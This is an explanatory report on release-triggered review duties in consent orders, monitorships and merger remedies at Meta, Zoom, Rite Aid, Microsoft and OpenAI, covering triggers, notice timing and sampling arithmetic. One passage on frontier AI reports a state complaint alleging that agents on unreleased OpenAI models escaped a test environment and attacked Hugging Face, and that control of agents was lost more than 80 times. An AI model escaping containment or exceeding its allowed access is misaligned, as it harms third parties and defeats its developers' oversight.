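# Release-Triggered Review of Product Changes at Monitored Technology Firms and Frontier AI Developers

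## What a release-triggered review is, and what annual reviews miss

A release-triggered review is an examination that starts because a company is about to change a product. Before the company launches a new service or significantly changes an existing one, it has to tell someone or go through an examination, and sometimes it has to delay the launch until the examination ends. Most oversight of companies follows a calendar instead. An auditor comes every year or two and looks at whatever the company is doing at that point.

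Duties like this mostly bind one company at a time, through settlements with regulators, court judgments and merger conditions. A legislature could place the same duty on a whole industry, but it would need a different justification. A company that settles has usually given a regulator some reason to watch it closely and has agreed to the terms, whereas a statute would also cover companies that nobody has accused of anything.

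### Consent orders, monitors and merger remedies

The usual legal instrument in the United States is the consent order, a binding settlement between a firm and an agency, with penalties for breach. The two sides negotiate the terms and, where a judge has to approve them, jointly ask the court to do so. In *U.S. v. Facebook, Inc* (2020), for example, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered a joint request from the government and Facebook to enter an order they had already agreed on.

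Someone then has to check that the firm keeps its word. A monitor is an independent person or team who does this under a settlement or court order, often for years and usually at the firm's expense. In its privacy and security cases, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, relies on assessors, outside examiners with narrower duties. An assessor tests the firm's privacy or security program at set intervals and reports on it, while a monitor can often follow the firm's conduct from week to week, question staff and hear complaints. Assessors do have some independence from the firm that pays them. Under the FTC's order against Facebook, the company cannot claim legal privilege over their work, according to a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye.

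A merger remedy is a condition that a competition agency sets for approving a merger. Some remedies, such as selling a division, are completed within months. Others are promises about future conduct, such as continuing to supply rivals on fair terms. Agencies often want a monitor for these promises because the company may be tempted to break them for as long as they are in force.

Firms agree to all this because they also benefit. In 2019 Facebook accepted a $5 billion penalty and twenty years of oversight. In return, according to Kelley Drye, it neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the FTC agreed that the order resolved its claims that the company, its officers and its directors had violated a 2012 order. Rohit Chopra, a commissioner who dissented, called this a "legal shield". The FTC also avoided the risk of going to court. Noah Phillips, a commissioner who supported the deal,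 said he was certain it was better than what the agency might have won there.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, made a similar trade in August 2026, days into a trial over the safety of teenagers on its platforms. *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), published the day after the announcement and before the court had accepted the deal, describes a settlement of up to about $17 billion, with a series of product changes, an independent auditor and no admission of wrongdoing. About $5 billion depends on whether Meta's rivals take on comparable obligations. A firm under special terms has good reason to want its competitors under them too. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University who took part in the same discussion, was suspicious of this motive. His early reading was that Meta was trying to steer future regulation towards industry self-regulation, under terms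 that didn't let outsiders see the company's internal data.

### The five parts of an obligation

The bargain is simpler in a merger or a restructuring, since the firm gets its deal. The bargain with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a good example because it is short and public. In October 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a social mission in its charter, under the control of its nonprofit parent. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions on which the state agreed not to object.

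Any release-triggered obligation needs five parts: a trigger, a notice, a review window, some power for the reviewer, and a consequence for breach. The memorandum has all five, although its triggers are changes in governance rather than in products.

| Part | What it settles | OpenAI's terms with California |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event starts the duty | A change of control of the for-profit company, a change to its mission, a charter amendment that weakens the nonprofit's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California |
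| Notice | What the firm must send, and when it counts as sent | A written notice with all material facts; an incomplete one does not count as filed |
| Review window | How long the firm must leave between complete notice and going ahead | At least 21 days before the nonprofit gives its consent |
| Reviewer's power | What the reviewer may demand or forbid | The Attorney General may request more information and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense; there is no express veto |
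| Consequence of breach | What happens if the firm ignores the duty | Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco; there is no fixed penalty |

A weak entry in one row can undo the others. Without the rule on incomplete notices, for example, OpenAI could start the 21 days with a one-page letter and answer questions so slowly that the window ended before the state's experts had anything substantial to read. Other drafters get similar protection from tolling, which stops the clock, for example while requested information is missing. Drafters also have to decide what happens if the reviewer does not act before the window ends. Under a rule of deemed clearance, permission is then automatic, so a reviewer who is short of staff approves changes by default.

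### Reviewing, notifying and waiting

A duty to review a change internally, a duty to notify an outsider, and a duty to wait are quite different, though people often confuse them. The OpenAI memorandum has an example of each.

The internal duty belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board. It oversees safety in the development and deployment of models, and it can halt a release even where the company's risk thresholds would allow it. But its members are the company's own directors, and the memorandum does not require them to tell the state about any particular model. Facebook's duty to carry out privacy reviews before it launches new services is also internal.

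Under a duty to notify, an organization must tell an outsider about a change. OpenAI's nonprofit must give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, with no minimum number of days. Delaware obtained a similar promise of advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Without a waiting period, the outsider may have very little time to act on the notice. Such notice can still be useful when the aim is to let others prepare. The 2002 Microsoft antitrust judgment, for example, tied some of the company's disclosures to the test versions of its software.

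A duty to wait gives the reviewer time to study a change before the firm makes it. The 21 days in the table are a short example. Google promised the UK competition authority a longer standstill, a review window during which the firm must not make the change, before removing third-party cookies from its Chrome browser. A duty to wait does not by itself give the reviewer a right to refuse. The Attorney General has 21 days to study a change of control at OpenAI, but if he objects, he must persuade the company or go to court.

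Under the memorandum, California gets three weeks' notice if OpenAI wants to move its headquarters to Nevada but, oddly, no notice if it wants to release a far more capable model.

### What a fixed interval misses

If an outsider reviews a firm once a year, on a date unrelated to its launches, the time between a release and the next review can range from one day to almost a year. If releases are equally likely on every date, the average is about 183 days.

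Now suppose that the firm replaces its flagship product every 90 days. An annual outside review then catches only about 25% of releases (90/365) while they are still the flagship. The firm replaces the other 75% before anyone from outside looks at them. In general, if a product stays current for L days and reviews come every T days, with L shorter than T, the share of releases that reviewers miss is 1 − L/T.

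| Interval between reviews | Average wait after a release | Share of 90-day flagships replaced before a review |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 365 days | 88% |
| One year | 183 days | 75% |
| Six months | 91 days | 51% |
| Three months | 46 days | 1% |

These figures understate how much periodic reviews miss, because they are calculated as if a review took no time. If the examiner needs 30 days to reach a conclusion, the review has to begin within the first 60 days of a flagship's life to finish in time, so an annual review misses 84% of flagships. Release dates also aren't really random, because a firm that knows when the auditor is coming can launch the week after.

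A late review still has some value, because old products often stay in use after a new flagship arrives. Auditors can also go back through the records of past launches. This may expose a bad decision and lead to more care in the next one, though it can't change a release that has already happened.

Quarterly reviews (the last row of the table) would catch nearly every flagship, but on average only after it had been out for a month and a half. They would also take four reviews a year, the same number needed to review each release beforehand.

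### What periodic reviews do better

A reviewer who looks at one release, against a deadline, mostly sees what the firm has submitted about that release. An examiner who comes every year with no particular launch in mind is better placed to find out whether the compliance program as a whole works, including whether engineers actually bring their changes to the privacy or safety team and whether the firm made the fixes it promised last time.

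An annual audit can also catch changes that a release-triggered review misses. A release-triggered review depends on the firm to recognize that a trigger has occurred. If the firm's lawyers decide that a change is too small to count, they send nothing, and nobody outside the firm learns of it. An annual auditor can sample the changes that the firm did not report and ask why. The auditor may also notice that twenty small changes, none of which required notice, have added up to a new product.

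The two kinds of review are therefore better used together, as they were in the Facebook order. It required reviews of new services as well as an independent privacy committee, quarterly certifications by the chief executive and outside assessors. Kelley Drye pointed out that the order lacked an email hotline for employees to send security complaints to the FTC. The agency's settlement with the credit bureau Equifax over a data breach, reached the same week, included one, so employees there could report a problem without waiting for an audit or a launch.

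### Where frontier AI developers stand

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Its developer trains it over weeks or months by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, and saves versions along the way, called checkpoints. The developer may test dozens of checkpoints and release one, so it is hard to say when the product comes into existence. The developer may also use a model before releasing it. Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff or systems for anything beyond testing it, such as writing the company's code.

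Harm can occur even before a model is released. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a case against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents running on unreleased, experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A review triggered by public release, or even by internal deployment, would have missed the July attack because the models were still in testing.

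As of 6 December 2026, no frontier AI developer is known to be under a monitor whose terms require notice or review before it releases a model. The nearest equivalent is a voluntary, self-regulatory accord that technology leaders signed at the White House on 29 September, a date inferred from *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. They also promised internal safety teams by the same date and minimum internal standards for technical controls by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies have not tied that work to releases. An auditor hired under a voluntary pledge is not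 a monitor in the sense used here, because no agency or court backs the appointment.

Some companies that build AI are already under older consent orders, but those orders are about privacy. Meta's order requires it to review new services, which would presumably include an AI service that uses personal data, but the review need not cover other dangers a model might pose. A lawyer for Meta has also argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the order (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). X, the social network whose posts help to train the Grok models, petitioned the FTC on 15 May 2026 to set aside or modify the order it has been under since 2022 (Budington, *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, 2026). X argues that the order blocks its work on AI (Tech Times, *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy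 Order*, 2026). Three senators urged the FTC in July to refuse the petition (MediaPost, *Senators Urge FTC To Reject Musk Bid To Cancel Ad-Targeting Snafu Order*, 2026).

A first monitorship could still come out of the cases now under way. The FTC has confirmed that it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), but an investigation may end in a consent order or in no action. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October to demand stronger safeguards, especially for young users (Common Dreams, *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, 2026). California's suit seems most likely to lead to a monitorship, because it concerns the testing and control of the models themselves and asks for an injunction, and a court that grants one can appoint someone to monitor compliance. OpenAI responded that the state appears to be singling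 it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (quoted in Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). A rule for all of those labs would have to come from a legislature, and a comprehensive AI bill was still pending in Congress when California sued.

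## Deciding which changes must be reviewed

A good trigger is hard to write because a large technology firm changes its products many times a day, and nearly all of the changes are harmless. Someone, usually an employee of the firm, has to pick out the few that aren't before anyone has looked closely at any of them.

### The Facebook order, step by step

The main example is the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which replaced the terms of a 2012 order with new privacy terms for Facebook, now Meta. The government had alleged that Facebook violated the 2012 order by misleading users about who could access their data and by failing to run an adequate privacy program. The commissioners approved the new terms three to two.

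The trigger is very broad. Facebook must conduct a privacy review before it implements any "new or modified product, service, or practice" that involves personal information, however small the modification. "Practice" covers changes that no user would notice, such as a new internal use for data the company already holds. The definition of personal information is also broad, and includes photos, IP addresses and any identifier that can track a user across websites. Because nearly all of Facebook's products run on user accounts, limiting review to changes that involve personal information excludes few changes.

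A wide range of product changes can trigger a review, but the review itself covers only privacy. Reviewers must assess the risks to personal information, the safeguards against those risks, and whether users get enough notice and, where necessary, a chance to consent. A change to how Facebook ranks posts would require a review because ranking uses personal data, but the reviewers would not have to consider whether the new ranking causes teenagers to lose sleep.

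For every change, the company must record what the product is, what safeguards it will have and whether the reviewers approved it, approved it on conditions or rejected it. Oddly, the duty to describe a product covers only those that the company "ultimately implemented". The company need not describe a product that it dropped after reviewers rejected it, but if managers launched the product anyway, the record would have to include both the description and the rejection. The review clause does not expressly forbid such a launch. Internal review can still cause delays. Facebook reported in *Sharing Progress on Our Privacy Work* (2020) that its review had delayed a grant program for small businesses in Europe until it could confirm the safeguards for the data involved.

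Changes that present a "material risk" to personal information also need a fuller report, which the order calls a Privacy Review Statement. The order gives five examples of such changes:

- a completely new product, service or practice that has never had a privacy review
- a material change in what Facebook shares with another company it owns
- a modified product with a material change in how Facebook collects, uses or shares personal information
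- anything directed to minors
- anything involving health, financial, biometric or similarly sensitive information

The fuller report must cover what data the product will collect, how Facebook will use, keep and share it, what users will be told and agree to, what the risks are, and which safeguards exist or are still needed. It must also list any other known safeguards the company decided not to use, with a reason for each. This list is probably the most uncomfortable part to write, because if the product later causes harm, the report will show that the company knew of a safer design and why it chose another. The order expressly requires the company to finish the basic review before launch. It sets no such express deadline for the fuller report, although it uses the future tense for the data the product "will" collect.

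After each quarter, the company's compliance officers send a report to the chief executive and the assessor. It contains copies of all the fuller reports, a summary of them, and a list of every decision from the basic reviews. An outsider can use the list to check how the company sorted its changes, because it includes those the company did not consider material.

| Who | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
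| Company reviewers | The proposed change | Before launch |
| Chief executive | The quarterly report | After the quarter ends |
| Assessor | The fuller reports, the list of decisions and the summary | At least 21 days before the quarterly meeting of the board's privacy committee (14 days for the summary) |
| Board's privacy committee | Briefings on material risks from management and the assessor | Quarterly |
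| FTC | Signed certifications, the assessor's formal assessments and, if it asks, the quarterly report | Certifications within 45 days of the quarter's end; assessments every two years |

The chief executive and the compliance officers must personally certify to the FTC that the program complies. A false certification exposes them to individual civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC (2019). But the chief executive may rely on personal knowledge, certificates from staff, incident reports and the summary in the quarterly report. If a product team wrongly treats a risky change as minor, that summary will omit it, and the chief executive can sign in good faith.

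### Facebook reviews itself

Facebook carries out this review itself. No outsider has to see a change before launch, and the assessor examines the process afterwards. A change launched on the first day of a two-year assessment period could be about 800 days old when the formal assessment reaches the FTC: 730 days for the period, 60 for the assessor to finish and 10 for the company to send it. The assessor would learn of the change much sooner from the quarterly reports and could raise it with the board's committee without managers present, but the change would already be in use.

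Rohit Chopra, one of the two dissenting commissioners, objected to this, arguing that Facebook could decide for itself how much information to harvest "as long as it creates a paper trail" (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, 2019). He also pointed out that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had been assessing Facebook under the 2012 order while Facebook was breaking it. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, wanted an independent panel of experts with authority to review all of Facebook's new products for at least five years.

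Meta views the arrangement more favorably. Michel Protti, its chief privacy and compliance officer for products, credits the assessor's feedback with speeding up improvements (Protti, 2025, *Reflecting on Meta's $8 Billion Investment in Privacy*). The assessor's first report, from June 2021, hasn't resolved this difference of opinion, because the FTC relied on it when proposing tougher terms in 2023 and Meta (2024) rejected the agency's reading of it.

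Chopra's criticism seems to describe the text accurately, since the company itself decides what happens before launch. But an outside panel would soon have had more changes than it could review.

### Too many changes to read

Meta's *Investing in Privacy* (2024) reported that the company's privacy reviews covered an average of 1,200 products, features and data practices a month. A year later Protti put the figure at 1,400, and Meta's more recent *Privacy progress update* puts it at 1,800. The latest figure amounts to about 21,600 a year, or 86 every working day. An outside panel would need about eleven full-time people to spend an hour on each, or about 86 to spend a day on each.

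Too many notices raise staff costs and also weaken the review itself. A reviewer who has approved eighty harmless changes in a day is likely to approve the next one too, and a firm that wants to hide a bad change can submit it with the rest. So any outside reviewer with a trigger as broad as Facebook's would also need a way to sort the notices, and would probably end up using the firm's method.

Meta sorts changes largely by whether they look familiar. It has turned past decisions into hundreds of standard requirements, such as deleting user data within a set time after a request, which product teams apply to routine changes. Products that the requirements may not cover, including some AI features, go to senior experts, whose decisions then become new requirements. This is a sensible way to handle a large number of changes, but it can miss the risks of using a familiar feature in a new setting.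 For example, suggesting people a user might know is routine on a social network but could be dangerous in a dating service.

Software now does much of the risk assessment. In May 2025, the US public broadcaster NPR reported on internal documents it had obtained, according to which Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025)). For years, people had done almost all of them. Meta responded that it improves its processes as risks change, partly to streamline decisions (TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec*). By March 2026, AI did a first pass in most cases, while experts double-checked for accuracy and concentrated on new and high-impact cases, according to Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026).

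How good this is depends on what the double-checking involves, which Protti does not explain in detail. If an expert looks at every result, AI mainly saves typing. If experts look only at what the AI flags, the AI determines which changes a person sees. The review clause in the Facebook order does not specify who or what must conduct the review. Its drafters may not have thought they needed to in 2019. A drafter today should specify whether a person must decide which changes are treated as low-risk.

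### The triggers for Zoom and Rite Aid

The FTC's order against Zoom, the video-meeting company, specifies who must review changes. The FTC (2021) finalized the order in January 2021 over allegations that Zoom had misled customers about security and compromised the security of some Mac users. The *Decision and Order* requires designated security personnel to review "all new Meeting Services software or software updates, prior to release". It defines these personnel as Zoom employees, or others working on its behalf, who have training in secure software development.

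The FTC alleged that Zoom had described one update as "minor bug fixes" without disclosing that it would install a web server on users' devices, according to Ad Law Access' *Zoom Agrees to Settle FTC's Data Security Charges* (2020). If the trigger covered only important updates instead of "all" updates, a company could have avoided reviewing that one by calling it minor. The order also bars Zoom from misrepresenting the material changes in an update.

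Such a broad trigger is workable for Zoom because the review is narrow. The reviewers check each update for commonly known security flaws, using public lists, and Zoom must fix or otherwise mitigate any they find. They also determine whether the update is designed to bypass a security feature in a third-party browser or operating system. If it is, Zoom may release it only if the reviewers conclude that the bypass creates no material risk to users' information, or if Zoom adds protections that offset the risk. The company still decides what counts as material, but a trained person makes that decision after examining the update and considers only one specific danger. Much of this checking is also easy to automate, unlike the open-ended judgment of whether a new product respects people's privacy.

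The trigger does not cover apps that other companies offer through Zoom's store, or changes in practice that involve no new software, such as letting more employees see stored recordings. A different clause of the order does limit employee access to those recordings.

The order against the drugstore chain Rite Aid is narrower still. It settled charges that the company had failed to prevent harm to customers from facial recognition in hundreds of its stores, and it bans the company from using the technology there for security or surveillance for five years (FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*). For other systems that use customers' biometric information for those purposes, the FTC's *Decision and Order* in the case requires a written risk assessment and documented testing before deployment. The company must repeat both at least every twelve months.

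The order does not expressly require Rite Aid to retest a system whenever it changes. It imposes only a general duty to evaluate and adjust the whole monitoring program when something may materially affect the program's effectiveness. If a supplier replaced the matching software a week after the annual test, Rite Aid could, on a narrow reading of the order, run the new version for another 51 weeks before it had to test it.

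That reading is risky for the company because another clause requires Rite Aid to stop using a system if it lacks reliable scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate. Tests of the old software are poor evidence about the new version, so a careful lawyer would advise testing again. The drafters could have removed the doubt by adding "and before any change to the software, the cameras or the conditions of use".

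| | Facebook | Zoom | Rite Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any new or modified product, service or practice involving personal information | All new meeting software and updates | First use of a biometric security or surveillance system, then at least every 12 months |
| Reviewer | The company, with no rule on who | Designated people with security training | The company, with no rule on who |
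| Subject of the review | Privacy risks of any kind | Known security flaws and the bypassing of other firms' protections | Harm from wrong results, including unequal harm by race, sex, age or disability |
| Later changes | Trigger a new review | Trigger a new review | No express trigger |

### Broad, listed and measurable triggers

A drafter has three basic choices: cover every change and sort by risk, list the changes that count, or set a measurable threshold.

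When a trigger covers every change, a firm can't escape it by calling a change minor, and it still applies to products that nobody had imagined when the order was written. But it also catches many more changes, so the process depends on the sorting step. A broad trigger is therefore most useful where the basic review takes little work, as at Zoom, or where the firm only has to keep a record that an outsider can search later.

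A list is easier to enforce. Meta's August 2026 settlement with state attorneys general is an example, although it lists product rules rather than events that start a review. Meta agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day, block them between midnight and 6 a.m., and bar them from using cosmetic surgery filters (Smalley (2026), in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion*). A parent with a teenager's phone could check most of these rules. But lists are based on past problems and can miss new ones. The ban on cosmetic surgery filters would not cover a different feature that also made teenagers unhappy about their looks. Similarly, Rite Aid's order would not require an assessment of a system that flagged suspected thieves from purchase records alone, because that system would use no biometric information.

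Measurable thresholds leave the least to argue about, because two people counting the same users should reach the same number. The Facebook order sets such a threshold for reporting incidents rather than for reviewing product changes. Facebook must report to the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside developer or other third party obtained or used the information of 500 or more users in breach of Facebook's terms.

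A threshold based on the number of people affected works less well before a launch, when there is nobody to count yet. The drafter has to use something the firm can measure beforehand, such as how many users will receive the feature, but the firm can keep that number low by starting with a small trial. The right threshold also depends on the firm. A threshold of 500 users would catch almost every change at Meta, whose products nearly four billion people use, but very few at a start-up. Most importantly, the number of users doesn't measure how dangerous a change is, since a location feature for 300 people hiding from violent partners matters more than a new emoji for a billion people.

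All three approaches are better than requiring review of any "material" change and letting the firm decide what counts. The product team making that decision wants to launch on time. If it decides that a change is material, it has to write a long report that includes the safer designs it rejected, and the FTC can later ask to see it. Otherwise, it writes only a short entry, so even honest teams can drift towards deciding that changes aren't material. The five examples in the Facebook order help, but two of them contain the word "material", so applying those two requires the same judgment.

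The most promising arrangement probably combines a log, automatic triggers and the firm's own judgment. The firm logs every change with a one-line explanation. A change goes to full review automatically if it would reach more than a certain number of users or is on a list of sensitive types, such as anything for minors or anything that uses health data. The firm can send other changes to full review if it judges them material, but it can't exempt a change that qualifies automatically. The Facebook order already has most of these parts, and a drafter could get close by removing the word "material" from its examples and making each one a rule that applies on its own.

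How many changes a review requirement can reasonably cover also depends on who has to obey it. A regulator can justify covering every change at a firm that it has accused of breaking an earlier order, especially a firm of Meta's size. Protti proposed the settlement as a roadmap for wider privacy regulation in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020). But Meta reports that it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy program since 2019 and that more than 3,000 employees support it. Few of its competitors could do anything similar. A rule for a whole industry would need a list or a threshold, so that small firms and firms with no record of wrongdoing could tell in advance whether it applied to them.

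### What a sorting error costs

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm makes 1,000 changes a year. Each one gets a short basic review, and the firm sends 5% of them, or 50, to full review. Suppose that 40 of the changes are risky and that the sorting step misses one risky change in ten. The firm then sends 36 risky changes and 14 harmless ones to full review. The other four risky changes go out after only the basic review.

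This looks like success to the firm because nearly three-quarters of its full reviews concern something risky, and 946 of the 950 changes in the low-risk pile (99.6%) belong there. An assessor who checks a random sample of 100 changes from that pile has only a 36% chance of drawing at least one of the four mistakes. Mistakes are even harder to find if risky changes are rarer.

| Risky changes per 1,000 | Sent to full review | Missed | Chance that a random sample of 100 contains a missed one |
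|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 20% |
| 40 | 36 | 4 | 36% |

A sample with no mistakes is therefore weak evidence that the sorting works. The assessor would have to check about 415 of the 950 changes to have a 90% chance of drawing at least one of four mistakes.

The firm could instead send more changes to full review. If doubling the number to 100 halved the misses from four to two, and each full review took five working days, the extra reviews would take 250 working days and catch two more risky changes. That would be worthwhile if one of them would have exposed the medical records of a million people, but hard to justify if both were confusing consent screens. At Meta's volume of 21,600 changes a year, the original invented rates would mean 1,080 full reviews and about 86 missed changes, or more than one a week.

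A more detailed log makes mistakes easier for the assessor to find. Suppose each entry shows whether the change involves minors, sensitive data or sharing with other companies, that 150 of the 950 low-risk changes do, and that all four mistakes are among them. If the assessor samples 100 changes from those 150 instead of from all 950, the chance of finding at least one mistake rises from 36% to 99%.

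## Choosing the moment when notice is due

When a change requires notice, the firm must give it by a set deadline. If the deadline is too early, the notice describes a product that will still change considerably, and if it is too late, the recipients have little time to act before the launch. The drafter must also choose the deadline years in advance, without knowing how the firm will schedule its products by then.

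The Microsoft antitrust judgment tied the notice date to the firm's own test versions, and a long series of reports to the court documents the results.

### Two deadlines tied to test versions

The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998, and the courts found that it had illegally protected the monopoly of its Windows operating system. The threat to that monopoly came from middleware, software such as a web browser that runs on top of an operating system and can run other programs. Programs written for a browser instead of for Windows work on any computer that has the browser, which makes it easier for users to leave Windows. But a rival browser first has to work well on Windows, so its makers need to know the programming interfaces, the defined ways for a program to use Windows functions.

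The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) therefore required Microsoft to publish the interfaces that its own middleware used, and set two deadlines for new products. For a new major version of middleware, such as Internet Explorer, the documentation was due no later than the last major beta test release. (A beta is an unfinished version that a firm gives to outsiders to try.) For a new version of Windows, it was due in a "Timely Manner", which the judgment defines as when Microsoft first releases a beta either through a subscription to MSDN, its network for software developers, or in 150,000 or more copies.

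This duty only required Microsoft to disclose information to other software makers, hardware makers, internet companies and PC manufacturers, who could use it to make their products work with Windows. They had no right to object to a release, and Microsoft didn't have to wait for their comments. Nobody was checking whether the new Windows was safe. The Technical Committee, a monitor of three software experts, could read the source code, question employees and report suspected breaches to the government, but it could not block a release either.

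The judgment also defined a "major" version of middleware as one whose version number was a whole number or had a single digit after the decimal point. Internet Explorer 5.5 would qualify, but 5.51 would not. This rule was easier to apply than the term "material", but Microsoft chose the version numbers and so could influence which releases counted as major.

The U.S. Department of Justice explained the choice of betas in *Public Comments on the Revised Proposed Final Judgment*, its response to more than 32,000 comments on the proposed settlement. Some commenters wanted Microsoft to disclose an interface as soon as its own developers heard about it. The department considered this unworkable because a developer might first hear about an interface in an informal email or a hallway conversation, long before Microsoft had finished or tested it. Outside firms could then build products around an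 interface that Microsoft later dropped. The department thought an interface should be settled enough to document by the last beta. Outsiders can also see when a beta comes out, so they can tell that the documentation is due without access to the firm's internal schedule.

### How much warning a beta gives

According to U.S. Department of Justice figures, the last major beta of middleware had come two to seven months before the commercial release, and usually three or four. A rival that needed six months to adapt its browser would therefore usually have been two or three months behind Microsoft at launch, even if Microsoft met its deadline exactly.

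The lead time was longer for Windows because its deadline depended on the first widely available beta instead of the last one. Microsoft offered the first beta of Windows Vista to MSDN subscribers on 27 July 2005 and put Vista on sale to consumers 552 days (about 18 months) later, on 30 January 2007. Business customers could get Vista from 30 November 2006, 491 days after the first beta.

If Microsoft had instead given the first beta only to a small group of invited testers and had not involved MSDN until the second, on 23 May 2006, the documentation would have been due 300 days later than it was. The lead time would have fallen to 252 days, with no change to Vista or its launch date.

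The lead time also varied between versions. Microsoft released the Windows 7 beta to MSDN subscribers in January 2009 and put the product on sale that October, so the same rule gave only about nine months' notice. The federal version of the rule had expired by then, but the states had kept theirs in force. A software maker that had planned around Vista's schedule would have had less time than it expected.

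### When the firm has no beta

Several commenters saw the weakness in this arrangement before the court approved it. The original draft referred to 150,000 beta testers, and they pointed out that Microsoft had probably never had that many, even if it had handed out that many copies. The parties changed "testers" to "copies" and added the MSDN alternative. The commenters also feared that Microsoft would run smaller betas. The U.S. Department of Justice thought this unrealistic because Microsoft needed wide testing to sell a good product, but said it would consider an action for contempt of court if Microsoft's testing practices changed materially.

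The government was probably right about Microsoft in 2002. Repairing a faulty operating system was expensive once it was on millions of computers, and customers wanted compatible programs on the first day. But the threat of contempt looks weak, because the judgment didn't require Microsoft to hold betas and a company that cut them back could offer a good business reason. The government also assumed that, without a qualifying beta, the documentation would be due when the product came out. The definition doesn't expressly say this, and even on that reading, rivals would have had no lead time.

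The middleware deadline was also open to manipulation. Nobody can be sure which beta is the last until the product ships, so a firm that is late with its documentation can announce another one. The government answered some of these concerns by saying that "last major beta test" had a specific meaning in Microsoft's own release schedule, but that still left Microsoft to decide which beta was the last.

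Continuous updating makes the problem worse because it can leave outsiders with no notice. A firm that updates its browser every four weeks, and runs each beta for the four weeks before release, would give outsiders 28 days' notice 13 times a year. If the firm instead drops the beta, turns a feature on for 1% of users and expands the group when nothing breaks, outsiders would get no notice, and the firm may not have a new version number to announce.

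One fix is to make notice due at the first beta or a fixed number of days before general release (say, 90), whichever comes first. The table shows the difference this would make.

| Release pattern | Lead time with a beta deadline alone | Lead time with a 90-day minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Vista | 552 days | 552 days |
| Middleware with its only beta two months before release | About 60 days | 90 days |
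| An update every four weeks, each with a four-week beta | 28 days | 90 days |
| Gradual rollout with no beta | None | 90 days |

With the minimum, the firm in the third row would always have at least three unreleased updates under notice, and it would have to decide what went into each of them three months ahead. If the obligation covered every change, this would more or less end monthly updating. A long notice period therefore only makes sense with a narrow trigger, so that the firm can keep fixing bugs every four weeks while giving notice only for new products.

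A fixed number of days is also easier to apply to a whole industry. The 150,000-copy figure came from the approximate number of MSDN subscribers, so it suited Microsoft at that time. A small software maker might never distribute 150,000 copies of anything, and another might have no beta program. The Microsoft drafters could study one company's habits and write a rule around them, but a legislature's rule would have to work for firms whose habits it didn't know.

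### Other ways to set the date

European merger conditions offer some alternatives. They concern access to interfaces more than notice, and none of the three below depends mainly on a beta release.

When the European Commission cleared Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn in 2016, Microsoft promised that rival professional networks would keep their existing level of connection with its Office programs for five years. Without a notice clause, rivals relying on such a promise may find out about a change when their product stops working. Google went further to get approval for buying Fitbit in 2020. It has to keep the Android interfaces that rival smartwatches need available free of charge for ten years, including later improvements to them. But a right to use improvements doesn't by itself give rivals advance notice of them.

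Broadcom's purchase of VMware in 2023 is the most interesting of the three for timing. Broadcom makes adapters that connect servers to storage, and the Commission worried that Broadcom would use VMware's software to disadvantage Marvell, its rival in that market. Broadcom promised to give Marvell and any newcomers the same access to interfaces, tools and technical support as its own adapter business for ten years.

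Under equal access of this kind, a rival should get a new interface on the same day as the firm's own team, however often the product changes. This requires no beta and no fixed number of days. The commenters in the Microsoft case had asked for something close to this, and the objection about hallway conversations applies here too. Counting from the first written specification instead of the first conversation partly answers that objection. Someone would still need to look inside the company to find out when its own team received the specification, so equal access depends on a monitor much more than a beta deadline does.

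A version of it could work for reviews too. A reviewer isn't competing with the firm's engineers, so it doesn't need every early draft. The order could entitle the reviewer to the test results on the day the firm's own launch committee gets them. The firm couldn't hold the results back from the reviewer without also holding them back from the people who decide on the launch.

The 2025 judgment against Google over its search monopoly imposes a similar but narrower duty. Google must publicly disclose material changes to its search advertising auctions, so that it can't raise prices by quietly adjusting them. Like software makers under the Microsoft judgment, advertisers get information but no power to stop the change. Google again makes the first judgment about which changes are material.

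### Nearly nine years to get the documents right

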